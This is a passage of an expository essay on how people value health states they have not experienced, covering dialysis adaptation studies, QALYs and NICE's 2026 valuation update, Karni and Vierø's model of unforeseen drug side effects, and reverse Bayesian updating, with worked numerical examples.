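Multiplying the value of a year with the illness by the number of years gives *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. Ten years at 0.8 are 8 QALYs. When the person who gave the value is healthy, that 0.8 is based on a guess about life with the illness.

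### What dialysis patients felt and what healthy people expected

Sackett and Torrance found in 1978 that patients on dialysis for kidney failure rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Following up on this gap, *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) examined which group was wrong.

One study compared 49 patients who spent about three hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that filters the blood with healthy people matched by sex and race and of similar age and education. Everyone carried a palmtop computer for a week. For most pairs, it beeped at a random moment in every 90 minutes of the day, and they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered 39 times on average and healthy people 43 times. These reports depend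 much less on memory than interviews do, and they leave people less room to present themselves as coping well.

At the end of the week, both groups read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what their moods would be if they were that patient. The patients also estimated what their moods would be if they had never had kidney trouble.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
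|---|---|---|
| Reported during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled for that week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The difference between 0.70 and 0.83 is not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a small difference. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.32. Healthy people rated their own typical week at 0.67 and a week on dialysis at −0.38, so they expected a drop of 1.05, more than three times the upper limit of that interval. They also predicted that an average moment on dialysis would be unpleasant, but patients found it mildly pleasant.

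Patients made a similar mistake in the other direction. They thought lifelong health would have put them at 1.16, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients may have imagined the joy of recovering and assumed it would last.

The sample gives some reason for caution, because only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part and the team had excluded people with dementia, among others. Patients who declined rated their typical mood at 0.74 on a questionnaire, so the volunteers were probably not unusually cheerful. But nobody could question the patients who had died or given up treatment, and their experience is also part of what a newly diagnosed person faces.

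As Riis and colleagues point out, people value achievement, meaning and identity as well as mood, so a patient in good spirits may still mind having lost a career. This could explain why the patients in the 1978 study rated their lives at only 0.56, although the patients with palmtops were about as cheerful as anyone else. Another possible explanation is that patients overrate full health, judging by the 1.16, and mark their own lives down by comparison. If so, 0.56 is too low, and the healthy people's 0.39 is too low by more than the difference between the two figures.

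### People who used to have a colostomy

If healthy people misjudge an illness only because they have never had it, people who have recovered from it should agree with those who still have it. An earlier study, *Whose utilities for decision analysis?* (Boyd 1990), asked patients, doctors and healthy people to value life with a colostomy. *Misremembering colostomies?* also included former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed. It surveyed 195 patients by post, 100 of whom had normal bowel function again, and recruited 567 members of the public online. All three groups valued life with a colostomy using the time trade-off method.

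Former colostomy patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower value than current patients did. They had learned what it is like, which is the knowledge Paul thinks a person needs, so inexperience cannot explain every disagreement of this kind.

The title suggests that former patients remember the colostomy as worse than it was. Memory probably plays some part, because transplant patients followed over time rated their earlier life much lower after a successful operation than they had while living it. But the colostomy survey compared two different groups of people. Those who disliked the bag most may have been the most eager to have the colostomy reversed, and some former patients may have had it too briefly to get used to it. Current patients may also think too well of a condition they cannot escape. The survey doesn't show which group is right, so asking only people who used to have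 a condition is not enough when those who still have it give a different answer.

### Why healthy people and patients disagree

Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe an *impact bias*, in which people overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings. They attribute this partly to people's failure to foresee how quickly they will adapt to misfortune.

Wilson and Gilbert's other explanation is that people focus on the event and neglect the rest of life. A healthy person asked about dialysis thinks of the machine and the needles, and forgets that she would still have dinner with friends and could watch television during the treatment. On Steele and Stefánsson's broad definition this is a case of unawareness, because she knows these things but does not consider them when making the judgement. A reminder might correct this, but it would do less for someone who already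 has these things in mind and fails to foresee how she will feel about life on dialysis after a year.

The evidence favours adaptation, though not decisively. Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies that make the neglect of ordinary life a less plausible cause. In their own study, they told all but seven of the healthy participants to imagine at least a year on dialysis, which allowed time to adapt, yet those participants' forecasts still averaged −0.35. However, they did not follow anyone from diagnosis onwards. Every patient had been on dialysis for at least three months, and those who had been on it for years were no happier than the rest. Early adaptation would explain this, but it could also be that dialysis had never lowered their moods much.

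Patients might instead be misreporting their happiness, either by exaggerating it to please the people who look after them or by remembering the good moments and forgetting the dull ones. The palmtop reports count against both explanations, since patients' recollections matched what they had reported at the time. Healthy people, however, recalled their own week as 0.23 worse than they had reported. If they underestimate other people's moods in the same way, this could account for about a fifth of their error about dialysis.

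Patients might also use the scale differently from healthy people. Suppose a patient and her healthy neighbour feel the same over dinner, but the patient calls the feeling "very pleasant" and the neighbour calls it "slightly pleasant". The neighbour could then imagine life on dialysis perfectly and still predict a lower rating than patients report. The gap would come only from how they label the experience, so it would not be evidence that imagination fails.

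Riis and colleagues admit they cannot rule out that the gap arises because patients label their moods too high on the scale, but they doubt it. In earlier work they found that the gap between patients and others grew when the points on the scale were defined more clearly, and that it persisted on scales where such relabelling could not occur. The size of the gap also counts against this explanation, since healthy people's forecast was 1.08 below the patients' average and patients would have to be labelling their moods more than a full step too high on a five-step scale.

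### Asking a stranger

If imagination is unreliable, a person could instead ask someone who has had the experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) reports two experiments that tested this. In one, 25 undergraduates took part in a study of five-minute speed dates. Before predicting how much they would enjoy a date, some of the women saw the man's photograph and read his profile, while the others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. In the other experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's assessment of them. Some read the full written assessment, which was negative, and the others learned only how a stranger had felt on receiving it (Harvard Gazette, *Do you know what makes you happy?*, 2009).

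In both experiments, the students who knew only the stranger's reaction predicted their own more accurately. Hardly any participants expected this. They thought the profile or the written assessment would be the better guide, and the women still wanted a photograph and profile for their next date. People also seem to overrate the advice of those close to them. Asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend, according to *Predicting what we will like*, a follow-up by Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015).

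A blog post by Bownds (2009) quotes Gilbert's team as saying that a stranger's report is a better guide than imagination when people react similarly and imagination errs a lot, and a worse one when people react differently and imagination errs little. The team knew of no way to tell which case is more typical of everyday life. In a thought experiment reported in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert guesses that two randomly chosen people would rank all human experiences in nearly the same order. He accepts that strangers are poor guides where reactions vary widely.

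The condition can be made more precise. Suppose people's reactions to an event spread around their average with standard deviation s. If two people's reactions are independent, the typical difference between them (the root mean square) is

$$\sqrt{s^2 + s^2} = s\sqrt{2}$$

Suppose people who imagine life with an illness misjudge it by b on average, and people who have the illness typically differ from their group's average by s. The typical error of imagination is then at least b. The typical error of relying on one stranger's report is s√2, because both the stranger and the person deciding may differ from the average. The report is therefore more accurate than imagination whenever s√2 is smaller than b. Averaging many strangers' reports brings the typical error down towards s, because only the person's own difference from the average remains.

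The dialysis figures easily meet this condition. Patients' average moods had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so one randomly chosen patient's report would miss another patient's mood by about 0.7. Healthy people's forecasts were too low by 1.08 on average, and variation among forecasters would add to the typical error. If a healthy person who fell ill would resemble these patients, she could predict her mood more accurately from one patient's report than from her own imagination, and more accurately still from several reports.

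It is harder to establish that a newly diagnosed person would resemble dialysis patients than that the students resembled one another. A speed date lasts five minutes, the students came from the same social network, and going on the date didn't make anyone a different person. A dialysis patient has had years to change her ambitions, and her report leaves out how hard that was. Paul raises a similar objection, that the people who testify to an experience have already been changed by it. A patient three years into treatment can also say little about the first three weeks, which the newly diagnosed person will have to live through too. The speed-dating result shows that people can trust their own simulations too much, which makes patients' reports worth collecting. Studies that follow people into illness are needed to establish how accurately those reports predict a stranger's next twenty years.

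### An operation that may cure or kill

The difference between 0.39 and 0.56 is large enough to change what a patient should do. Suppose a woman with failing kidneys can expect ten years on dialysis. A surgeon offers her an operation that gives her ten years in full health with probability 0.5 and otherwise kills her at once. The example is invented, except for the two dialysis values.

The operation is worth 0.5 × 10 × 1 = 5 QALYs. With the healthy people's value, dialysis is worth 10 × 0.39 = 3.9 QALYs, so she should have the operation. With the patients' value, dialysis is worth 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 QALYs, so she should refuse. The same reversal happens for any chance of success between 0.39 and 0.56. Riis and colleagues warn of this result, in which people who don't foresee adaptation choose needlessly risky surgery.

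The break-even value for a year on dialysis is 0.5. The patients' 0.56 is a good reason to think the true value is above that, and it is higher still if patients overrate full health. But she may know something about herself that the average doesn't reflect. If she cares most about long expeditions on foot, which three hospital sessions a week would rule out, 0.4 may be a sound estimate for her even though it would be wrong for most people.

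### Whose values a health service should use

A public health service has to use one set of values for everybody. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares a treatment's extra cost with the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it brings. Since April 2026, NICE's standard limit has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained.

Patients' values don't always favour patients. Suppose a drug costs £18,000 a year. It might keep people off dialysis and in full health, or it might keep alive people on dialysis who would otherwise die.

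| What a year of the drug achieves | With the public's 0.39 | With patients' 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Full health instead of dialysis | 0.61 QALYs, £29,500 per QALY | 0.44 QALYs, £40,900 per QALY |
| Life on dialysis instead of death | 0.39 QALYs, £46,200 per QALY | 0.56 QALYs, £32,100 per QALY |

The service can afford to prevent kidney failure but not to keep these patients alive if it uses the public's values, and the reverse if it uses the patients' values. This is because the better people cope with an illness, the more they gain from being kept alive and the less they gain from being cured.

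The argument for using patients' values is that patients know the state they are valuing. Riis and colleagues add that if healthy people exaggerate the misery of some conditions more than others, a health service that relies on their forecasts will misdirect its spending. It might spend money on preventing a disability that people learn to live with and neglect depression, which may continue to cause suffering.

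Defenders of the public's values can reply that adaptation is not always good. A patient may be content because she has learned to manage her treatment, or because she has stopped hoping to work again. In the second case, her high rating does not reflect what she has lost, and a service that relied on it would conclude that she has little to gain from a cure. Defenders can also argue that the service is a form of insurance. Taxpayers pay for it before they know which illnesses they will get, so it should reflect what they want to be protected against.

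Under the insurance argument, the public has a right to decide what matters, but their forecasts can still be wrong. People who buy insurance against kidney failure want to know how bad it is, and they would have reason to change their minds if they learned that patients are usually in a good mood. This suggests a compromise in which the public sets the values after hearing how patients fare. A practical difficulty is that, in Gilbert's experiments, people who had a description tended to prefer it to somebody else's report.

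According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), health states should be valued using the preferences of a representative sample of the UK population, which researchers should obtain by asking people to make choices. Patients describe their own health in a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula based on the public's preferences then turns their answers into a number. Some adaptation can still affect this number, since a patient who has stopped feeling anxious will report less anxiety.

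The formula is changing in 2026. The old one used a questionnaire with three levels of severity per question and preferences from the early 1990s. The new one has five levels and, according to board slides from NICE (2025), draws on the preferences of 1,200 people. NICE confirmed the switch on 27 August, according to Lamb's (2026) article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. Both versions use the public's preferences, so the change doesn't settle the dispute with patients.

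NICE commissioned a reanalysis of 39 earlier decisions, which shows how much depends on these numbers. The new formula raised the total QALYs with and without the treatment in every appraisal. For cancer drugs, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12 per cent. For drugs that treat other conditions without affecting length of life, such as migraine and psoriasis drugs, it rose by a median of 59 per cent. NICE acknowledges that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, and says it will promote the flexibility its methods already allow.

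## Choosing a new medicine that may have unknown side effects

NICE's questionnaire can record a side effect only after patients have begun to feel it. A patient offered a recently approved drug has to decide whether to take it before then. Trials have measured how often the drug works, and the leaflet lists the side effects found in them, but years of use may produce others that nobody has thought of. She cannot ask former patients about these or try to imagine them, because she has no description of them. She may still suspect that they exist, so this is a case of awareness of unawareness.

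*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) extends expected-value maximisation to a person who knows that a medicine may have side effects she cannot imagine. It adds a catch-all outcome, "none of the above", to her list of possible effects and shows when her choices imply both a probability and a value for it. This does not settle whether she can use that value to choose a drug.

### Nine states for two medicines

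In Karni and Vierø's example, two medicines treat the same condition, and patients must take them regularly. One has been in use for some time. The other has just been approved and was more effective in tests. Each can succeed, for instance by bringing cholesterol below a target, or fail. Each might also have long-term side effects that will not be discovered for some time. Karni and Vierø write x for any consequence that is neither success nor failure, and leave open whether there are many of these, one or none.

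Savage took the states of the world as given, but Karni and Vierø construct each state by specifying what every available act would lead to. If two drugs each have the same two known possible results, there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. Adding x as a third possible result gives 3 × 3 = 9. In general, n drugs with m known results and x give (m + 1)ⁿ states, of which mⁿ do not involve x. The probabilities below are invented.

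| State | Old drug | New drug | Fully describable? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | success | success | yes | 0.4500 |
| s2 | failure | success | yes | 0.2925 |
| s3 | success | failure | yes | 0.1200 |
| s4 | failure | failure | yes | 0.0780 |
| s5 | x | success | no | 0.0075 |
| s6 | x | failure | no | 0.0020 |
| s7 | success | x | no | 0.0300 |
| s8 | failure | x | no | 0.0195 |
| s9 | x | x | no | 0.0005 |

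The patient can already describe what both drugs do in s1 to s4, but in each of the other five states at least one drug does something she cannot describe. The two drugs' results are assumed to be independent, but her choice depends only on the total probability of each result for each drug. The old drug succeeds with probability 0.60 and yields x with probability 0.01, while the new one succeeds with probability 0.75 and yields x with probability 0.05.

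The entry x takes the place of success or failure, so a drug that lowers cholesterol and also causes some new side effect counts as x. The value of x therefore has to cover the whole result, including whether the drug worked.

A patient who considered only s1 to s4 could not express her suspicion by making her probabilities less precise. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, distinguish not knowing the probabilities from not knowing the states. Someone might put the chance that an untested coin lands heads between 45 and 55 per cent, but heads and tails are still the only results on the list. Likewise, giving a range of probabilities for success and failure does not add x to the possible results.

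### Bets on something nobody can name

Karni and Vierø want an observer to be able, in principle, to measure the probability and value of x from people's choices. They therefore consider bets as well as drugs. A bet assigns an outcome to every state, and they require that someone could deliver that outcome once the state is known.

Bets that pay only known outcomes are enough to measure the probability of a discovery. Suppose the patient can choose between a bet that gives her success if either drug produces anything new, and failure otherwise, and a lottery that gives her success with some known chance. If she believes the table, she is indifferent when that chance is 0.0595, the sum of the last five probabilities. (The prizes are medical results, which no bookmaker could hand over, so this is a thought experiment.)

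Measuring the value of x requires bets that pay x. Such a bet promises "the new consequence, whatever it turns out to be". That promise can be kept in s7, where the new drug has produced a new consequence, but it has no content in s1, where both drugs have succeeded and nobody has discovered anything. Karni and Vierø think it far-fetched that anyone could have preferences about a bet that pays x in s1. They allow bets to pay x only in s5 to s9, so the patient never has to consider getting x for certain.

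This makes possible a version of the test with the three holidays. We offer the patient two bets that differ only in s5 to s9. One pays failure there. The other pays a lottery with a chance q of success and a chance 1 − q of x. If she thinks x is worse than failure, some q makes her indifferent. With success worth 1 and failure 0,

$$q \times 1 + (1-q)\,u(x) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad u(x) = -\frac{q}{1-q}$$

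Indifference at q = 0.5 gives x a value of −1, and indifference at 0.9 gives it −9.

Karni and Vierø state seven axioms about her preferences among drugs, bets and lotteries over them:

1. She can rank all the options, and her ranking is consistent.
2. No option is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.
3. If she prefers one option to another, she still does after we mix each with the same chance of a third.
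4. She cares only about the chance of each outcome in each state, however the lottery produces it.
5. Her ranking of outcomes is the same in every state she thinks possible. (Rankings that involve x need only agree across s5 to s9.)
6. She is not indifferent among all the options.
7. Her ranking of what she might receive in s5 to s9 does not depend on what she would receive in s1 to s4.

The last axiom matters because no bet can pay x in s1 to s4. Without it, the value of x could change with the rest of the bet. Karni and Vierø prove that a person satisfies all seven if and only if she ranks every bet or drug f by

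$$V(f) = \sum_{s \in D} \pi(s)\,u(f(s)) \;+ \sum_{s \notin D} \pi(s)\,u^{*}(f(s))$$

and lotteries over them by the average of V. Here D contains the fully describable states, π(s) is her probability for state s, and u gives the values of the known outcomes. The function u* agrees with u on those and also gives a value to x, written u(x) below, which they call the "utility of the unknown". As in Savage's theorem, her choices fix both the probabilities and the values. If she gives s5 to s9 no probability, she is an ordinary maximiser of expected value.

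Karni and Vierø object to adding x as one more outcome in the standard theory, because acts in that theory can assign any outcome to any state, so the patient would have to rank "x for certain" against success. The standard theory also fixes the states in advance, so it cannot represent her probability that a discovery will happen or a change in that probability afterwards.

### How bad x would have to be

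With success worth 1 and failure 0, the two drugs have these expected values:

$$EV(\text{old}) = 0.60 + 0.01\,u(x), \qquad EV(\text{new}) = 0.75 + 0.05\,u(x)$$

The new drug is better if 0.15 + 0.04 u(x) is above zero, which means u(x) is above −3.75. The old drug is better only if x is worse than failure by more than 3.75 times the difference between success and failure. In the test above, a patient for whom u(x) is exactly −3.75 would be indifferent when q is about 0.79.

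If the patient's u(x) is −2, the new drug has an expected utility of 0.65 and the old one 0.58, so she takes the new one. If u(x) is −10, the figures are 0.25 and 0.50, so she stays with the old one. If she had considered only s1 to s4, she would have taken the new drug however much she feared the unknown, because she thinks it is more likely to succeed where the old one fails than the reverse.

In Karni and Vierø's own illustration, the patient instead values x above success, which can lead her to choose the new drug when she would choose the old one if x were left out of the table. That would be a strange attitude to a cholesterol pill, but it might suit someone whose illness no known treatment helps much.

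The answer is sensitive to the 0.05 chance of x. In the middle column below, the new drug's chance of success stays at 0.75, and any change in the chance of x is offset by its chance of failure. In the right-hand column, the chances of success and failure stay in the ratio 75 to 20.

| New drug's chance of x | Break-even u(x), success fixed | Break-even u(x), ratio fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none, new drug always better | none, new drug always better |
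| 0.02 | −15 | −17.4 |
| 0.05 | −3.75 | −3.75 |
| 0.10 | −1.67 | −1.23 |
| 0.20 | −0.79 | −0.17 |

At a probability of 0.01, the two drugs are equally likely to surprise her, so the possibility of a surprise does not affect the comparison. Between 0.02 and 0.10, the break-even value in the middle column changes by a factor of nine, and few patients could probably tell which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

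### Whether fear of the unknown is a reason

Karni and Vierø interpret u(x) as reflecting how the person feels about the unknown. Someone with a higher value is more excited by it than someone with a lower value, who is more afraid. But our patients with values of −2 and −10 both satisfy all seven axioms. If one of them wonders whether she is too frightened, the theorem doesn't help her, because it only represents the preferences she already has.

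This matters because the patient's u(x) must rest on some idea of how bad the surprise is likely to be, and that idea can be wrong. If the unknown side effect turned out to be a harmless change in the colour of her fingernails, she would no longer rate it at −10. By contrast, a traveller can prefer Cardiff to Bangkok as a matter of taste, with no further reason. Karni and Vierø describe a high value as "excitement, or optimism", but these are different, because years of use can show that optimism about a drug was a mistake, while excitement can't be refuted.

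An argument for the model is that people do refuse new drugs because nobody yet knows their long-term effects, and a theory that left out this attitude would predict their choices badly. People can also use the model to act on the attitude consistently. Suppose our patient turns down the new drug, which implies that her u(x) is below −3.75. A month later a third drug appears that succeeds with probability 0.80 and yields x with probability 0.15, and she takes it in place of the old one. That choice makes sense only if her u(x) is above −1.43. No single value of u(x) fits both choices, so she has a reason to reconsider one of them, although the model doesn't determine which.

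It can also help a patient who has not made up her mind. She may find it easier to answer the question about q than to choose between the drugs, and she can then use the formula to work out which choice follows from her answer. Her answer will still be unreliable if she has a poor idea of what x might be.

She could defend both choices by saying that the third drug's unknown side effects would probably be milder. That is a sensible belief, but the model cannot represent it, because x has the same value in it whichever drug produces x.

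### One number for every surprise

One number can represent very different consequences if it is their average and both drugs have the same mixture of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unknown side effects are either mild, with a value of −1, or grave, with a value of −20. If nine in ten are mild for both drugs, x is worth −2.9 for both, and the patient should take the new one.

Suppose instead that only half of the new drug's surprises would be mild, perhaps because it makes a permanent change to the body. Its x is then −10.5, while the old drug's is still −2.9. The new drug's expected value is 0.75 − 0.525 = 0.225 and the old one's is 0.60 − 0.029 = 0.571, so she should keep to the old one. A patient who used an x of −2.9 for both drugs would choose the new one, against her own estimate of its risks.

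The patient could replace x with two entries, "something mild I have not thought of" and "something grave I have not thought of". The mathematics can probably handle this. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) mentions later work by Vierø on a setting with potentially different unknowns. But splitting x helps only if she knows something about how the two drugs differ, such as how long each stays in the body.

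Grant and Quiggin's model, which Karni and Vierø describe, also has two unforeseen consequences, one better and one worse than every ordinary outcome. Any act that could lead to an unfavourable surprise then ranks below any act that could not. If only the new drug could lead to one, the patient would refuse it however well it worked and however unlikely the surprise. Since nearly every new treatment could go wrong in some unforeseen way, this seems far too cautious. Karni and Vierø's single number at least allows an unknown side effect to be a minor nuisance.

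Another option is to use many values at once. The essay *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* does this for its catch-all and counts one strategy as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment of values. If the patient's range for u(x) runs from −10 to 0, neither drug counts as better than the other.

### What the records of older drugs could supply

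Other people already know about some of the consequences a patient has not thought of. Karni and Vierø point out that someone making a decision may worry that she has neglected a relevant consequence through forgetfulness or inattention, and that the same mathematics applies. A patient might, for example, forget about the possibility of an allergic reaction. She can make such an oversight less likely by reading the leaflet and asking a pharmacist, but neither will help with a side effect that nobody has discovered.

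For that, she needs evidence about how often drugs have effects that nobody expected. People can gather this evidence because they can count unexpected effects without being able to name them in advance. If 3,000 people had taken the new drug for a year and none had an unexpected reaction, a rate above one in a thousand would be hard to believe, because even at one in a thousand the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. A year of use would not reveal effects that take ten years to appear, which are the ones in Karni and Vierø's example.

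Older drugs with long records can say something about slow effects. Steele and Stefánsson observe that people apparently learn to recognise the situations in which they are more likely to have missed something. Statisticians have rules for this kind of learning, which they developed for problems such as estimating whether the next animal caught will belong to a new species. Schipper studies one in which, after T observations of which k brought something new,

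$$P(\text{next is new}) = \frac{\alpha k + \theta}{T + \theta}$$

The parameter θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start, and α, here between 0 and 1, reflects how far past novelties lead her to expect more. Suppose θ is 1 and the results of 100 earlier drugs fell into six kinds, each new when it first appeared. The probability that the next drug does something new is then about 0.022 if α is 0.2 and about 0.057 if α is 0.8. If we replace the new drug's 0.05 with these probabilities and keep its probability of success at 0.75, the break-even value of x is −12.7 when α is 0.2 and −3.2 when α is 0.8.

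The same record therefore supports quite different choices. Schipper shows that an observer can work out α and θ from a person's choices, but this makes them part of that person's opinion, not facts determined by the record. The rule also ignores the order of the observations. This is reasonable when developers produce and test each drug in much the same way, but less so when the next drug works by a new mechanism.

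A discovery can also change the probability of further ones in either direction. If the new drug turns out to cause some specific harm, the patient adds it to her list, and the nine states become sixteen, nine of them fully describable. She may think that there is now one fewer surprise left to find. She may equally conclude that researchers understood the drug less well than she had assumed, and expect more. Karni and Vierø allow for both reactions, and for no change at all. (Reverse Bayesianism, the rule they use for the older possibilities, fixes only how likely these are relative to one another.)

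They also note that the species rules neither require nor provide a value for what turns up. A patient could estimate one by averaging the harm from earlier surprises, valued by the methods health economists use for known illnesses. That average may depend heavily on a few disasters. Suppose that of 50 past surprises, 49 were worth −1 and one, which killed people, was worth −200. The average is −4.98, and our patient should keep to the old drug. If the record happens not to include the disaster, the average is −1 and she should take the new one. Such an average is still much better than a feeling about the unknown when the drug closely resembles many older ones, but she has little besides that feeling to go on when it resembles none of them.

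### Telling unawareness from a probability of zero

So far the patient has suspected that her list is incomplete. Many patients don't suspect this, and an observer may want to know whether a particular patient does.

Karni and Vierø describe a pattern of choices that would reveal a patient's suspicion about a new drug. She prefers a bet on the new drug's success to a bet on the old drug's success when both are described without mentioning side effects, but she chooses the old drug for treatment. If success and failure were the only results she had in mind, taking the new drug would be no different from a bet that gives her success when the new drug succeeds and failure otherwise. Her choices therefore show that she is considering some other result, but not that she cannot name it, because she might be thinking of liver damage when the observer has listed only success and failure.

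A person who has never thought of a side effect may look like someone who has considered it and given it a probability of zero. Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, distinguishes the two with an example about buying a firm. A costly lawsuit may arise, and three contracts deal with it differently in the small print.

| Contract | Buyer's payoff if there is a lawsuit | Buyer's payoff if there is none |
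|---|---|---|
| 1: buyer bears the cost | 80 | 100 |
| 2: seller bears the cost | 100 | 100 |
| 3: seller bears the cost, buyer compensates seller if there is no lawsuit | 100 | 80 |

A buyer who gives the lawsuit a probability of zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, but prefers contract 2 to contract 3 because she is certain she would have to pay the compensation under contract 3. A buyer who gives "no lawsuit" a probability of zero is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 and prefers both to contract 1. Nobody can give zero to both, because the probabilities must add up to one. A buyer who is indifferent among all three contracts has therefore not given the lawsuit any probability, not even zero. She has overlooked the clause and sees each contract as buying a firm worth 100.

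Schipper represents this with a structure he developed with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier. His example in *Unawareness* (2014) is a firm whose owner has thought of the lawsuit but never of an innovation that could raise the firm's value, while the buyer has thought of the innovation but never of the lawsuit. The structure has four lists of states instead of one. The fullest list has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. Two shorter lists have two states each and mention only the lawsuit or only the innovation, and the shortest has a single state that mentions neither. Each person reasons within one list. A rule links the lists by deleting from a fuller description whatever the shorter one leaves out. Mathematicians call this arrangement a lattice.

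Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that a single standard list cannot represent unawareness under a few plausible conditions, which is why several lists are used. Suppose the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. She must also be unaware of her own unawareness, so she does not know that she doesn't know she is unaware of the lawsuit. But nobody can know that she is unaware of a particular lawsuit, since she would have to be thinking of it. "The buyer does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is therefore true in every state on the list. In the standard model, a person knows whatever is true in every state, so the buyer knows this too, which contradicts her not knowing it.

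Schipper proves that a modeller can reproduce an unaware buyer's choices by pooling all the states and assigning zero probability to every state she is unaware of. But the buyer does not hold these probabilities herself, since she could not state them without thinking of the lawsuit.

The lattice lets an outsider describe a patient who has no idea that anything is missing. Schipper notes that his work on the contracts did not cover awareness of unawareness, which is the suspicion that something is missing. A patient with that suspicion could draw up the nine-state table herself. The table cannot distinguish a patient who never suspected a surprise from one who considered the idea and dismissed it, because both act as if s5 to s9 had zero probability. Karni and Vierø's bets refer to the discovery of something new, so anyone who ranks them already has the idea in mind.

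Schipper's test has a similar difficulty, because it assumes that offering the contracts doesn't make the buyer think of the lawsuit. He accepts that this may be unrealistic, since people sometimes read the small print. A buyer might prefer one contract to a second and the second to a third, notice the clause in the third, and then prefer the third to the first. The observer could infer from this cycle that she had been unaware of something, but not what it was. The observer also couldn't repeat the experiment on her, because Schipper knows of no design that would reliably make a person unaware of an event again. A doctor who asks a patient whether she is worried about hearing loss has the same problem, because she may never have thought of it until he asked.

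## Drawing from an urn when an unannounced outcome appears

Once the doctor's question has made the patient think of hearing loss, she has to give it a probability and adjust the probabilities she already holds. Expected-value maximisation can be used to choose between options given the new probabilities, but it doesn't specify how to derive them from the old ones. Theorists and experimenters usually study this step with urns, where they can introduce a surprise on purpose and know the true proportions.

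### Why the usual rule of learning gives no answer

An agent draws marbles from an urn and puts each one back. She thinks the next marble will be red with probability 0.6 and blue with probability 0.4. The standard Bayesian rule for learning is *conditionalisation*. When she learns that E is true, her new probability for any A should be her old probability for A given E:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

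If someone is certain the next marble is red or blue, and a friend looks at it and tells her it isn't blue, her probability that it is red rises to 1. She rules out one possibility and reassigns its probability to those that remain.

Now she draws a green marble. To conditionalise on "green" she would need her old probability for green, and she never had one. (If she had thought of green and given it probability zero, the formula would divide by zero.) She has to add green to her list of outcomes, and because the probabilities must still sum to one, she has to take some probability from red and blue even though nothing has ruled them out.

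Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call the discovery of an unannounced outcome *expansion*. In the other kind of awareness growth, *refinement*, the agent notices a distinction within possibilities she had already considered, for instance that some red marbles are glass and others clay. Conditionalisation does not cover either kind, because it only redistributes probability over a fixed list of possibilities.

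### The rule and the number it leaves open

Karni and Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism in 2013 to fill the gap. For any two old possibilities A and B with positive probability, the ratio before and after the discovery should be the same:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

Suppose the agent gives green a probability of 0.1. She divides the remaining 0.9 between red and blue in the old ratio of 6 to 4, so red gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and blue gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If her friend then told her that the next marble was not green, conditionalisation would take her back to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule counts as Bayesian learning in reverse.

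The rule doesn't determine the 0.1. If green gets probability g, red gets 0.6(1 − g) and blue gets 0.4(1 − g). The ratio of red to blue stays the same whatever g is, so the rule allows any g. But the value she picks can change what she should do. Suppose a ticket costs 5.5 and pays 10 if the next marble is red. Before the surprise, the ticket was worth 6 and she should have bought it. If she now gives green 0.05, the ticket is worth 5.7 and she should still buy it, but if she gives green 0.1, it is worth 5.4 and she shouldn't.

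With more than one act there is more to fill in. Let there be two urns, the second of which she thinks is half red and half blue. As with the two medicines, there are four states to begin with and nine once a third result is possible. Reverse Bayesianism fixes the proportions among the old four and leaves the probabilities of all five new ones open. The economists Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum have proposed an extra assumption, *act independence*, under which the result of one act tells the agent nothing about the result of another. The probability of a state is then the product of the separate probabilities. If green has a chance of 0.1 in the first urn and 0.2 in the second, the nine states follow:

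| | Second urn red | Second urn blue | Second urn green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First urn red | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.108 |
| First urn blue | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| First urn green | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

The four old states keep their proportions of 3:3:2:2, and she supplies two numbers instead of five. She still has to find those two, and with a single urn the assumption doesn't help. It is also a strong assumption to make about surprises, because if the same person filled both urns, a green marble in one is a good reason to expect green in the other.

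### A surprise party

The rule looks compelling for red and blue because a green marble seems to have nothing to do with which of them is more common. In Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, the new possibility is relevant to how the old ones compare. In one, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then another friend points out something that had not occurred to him, that they may have been planning a surprise party for his birthday.

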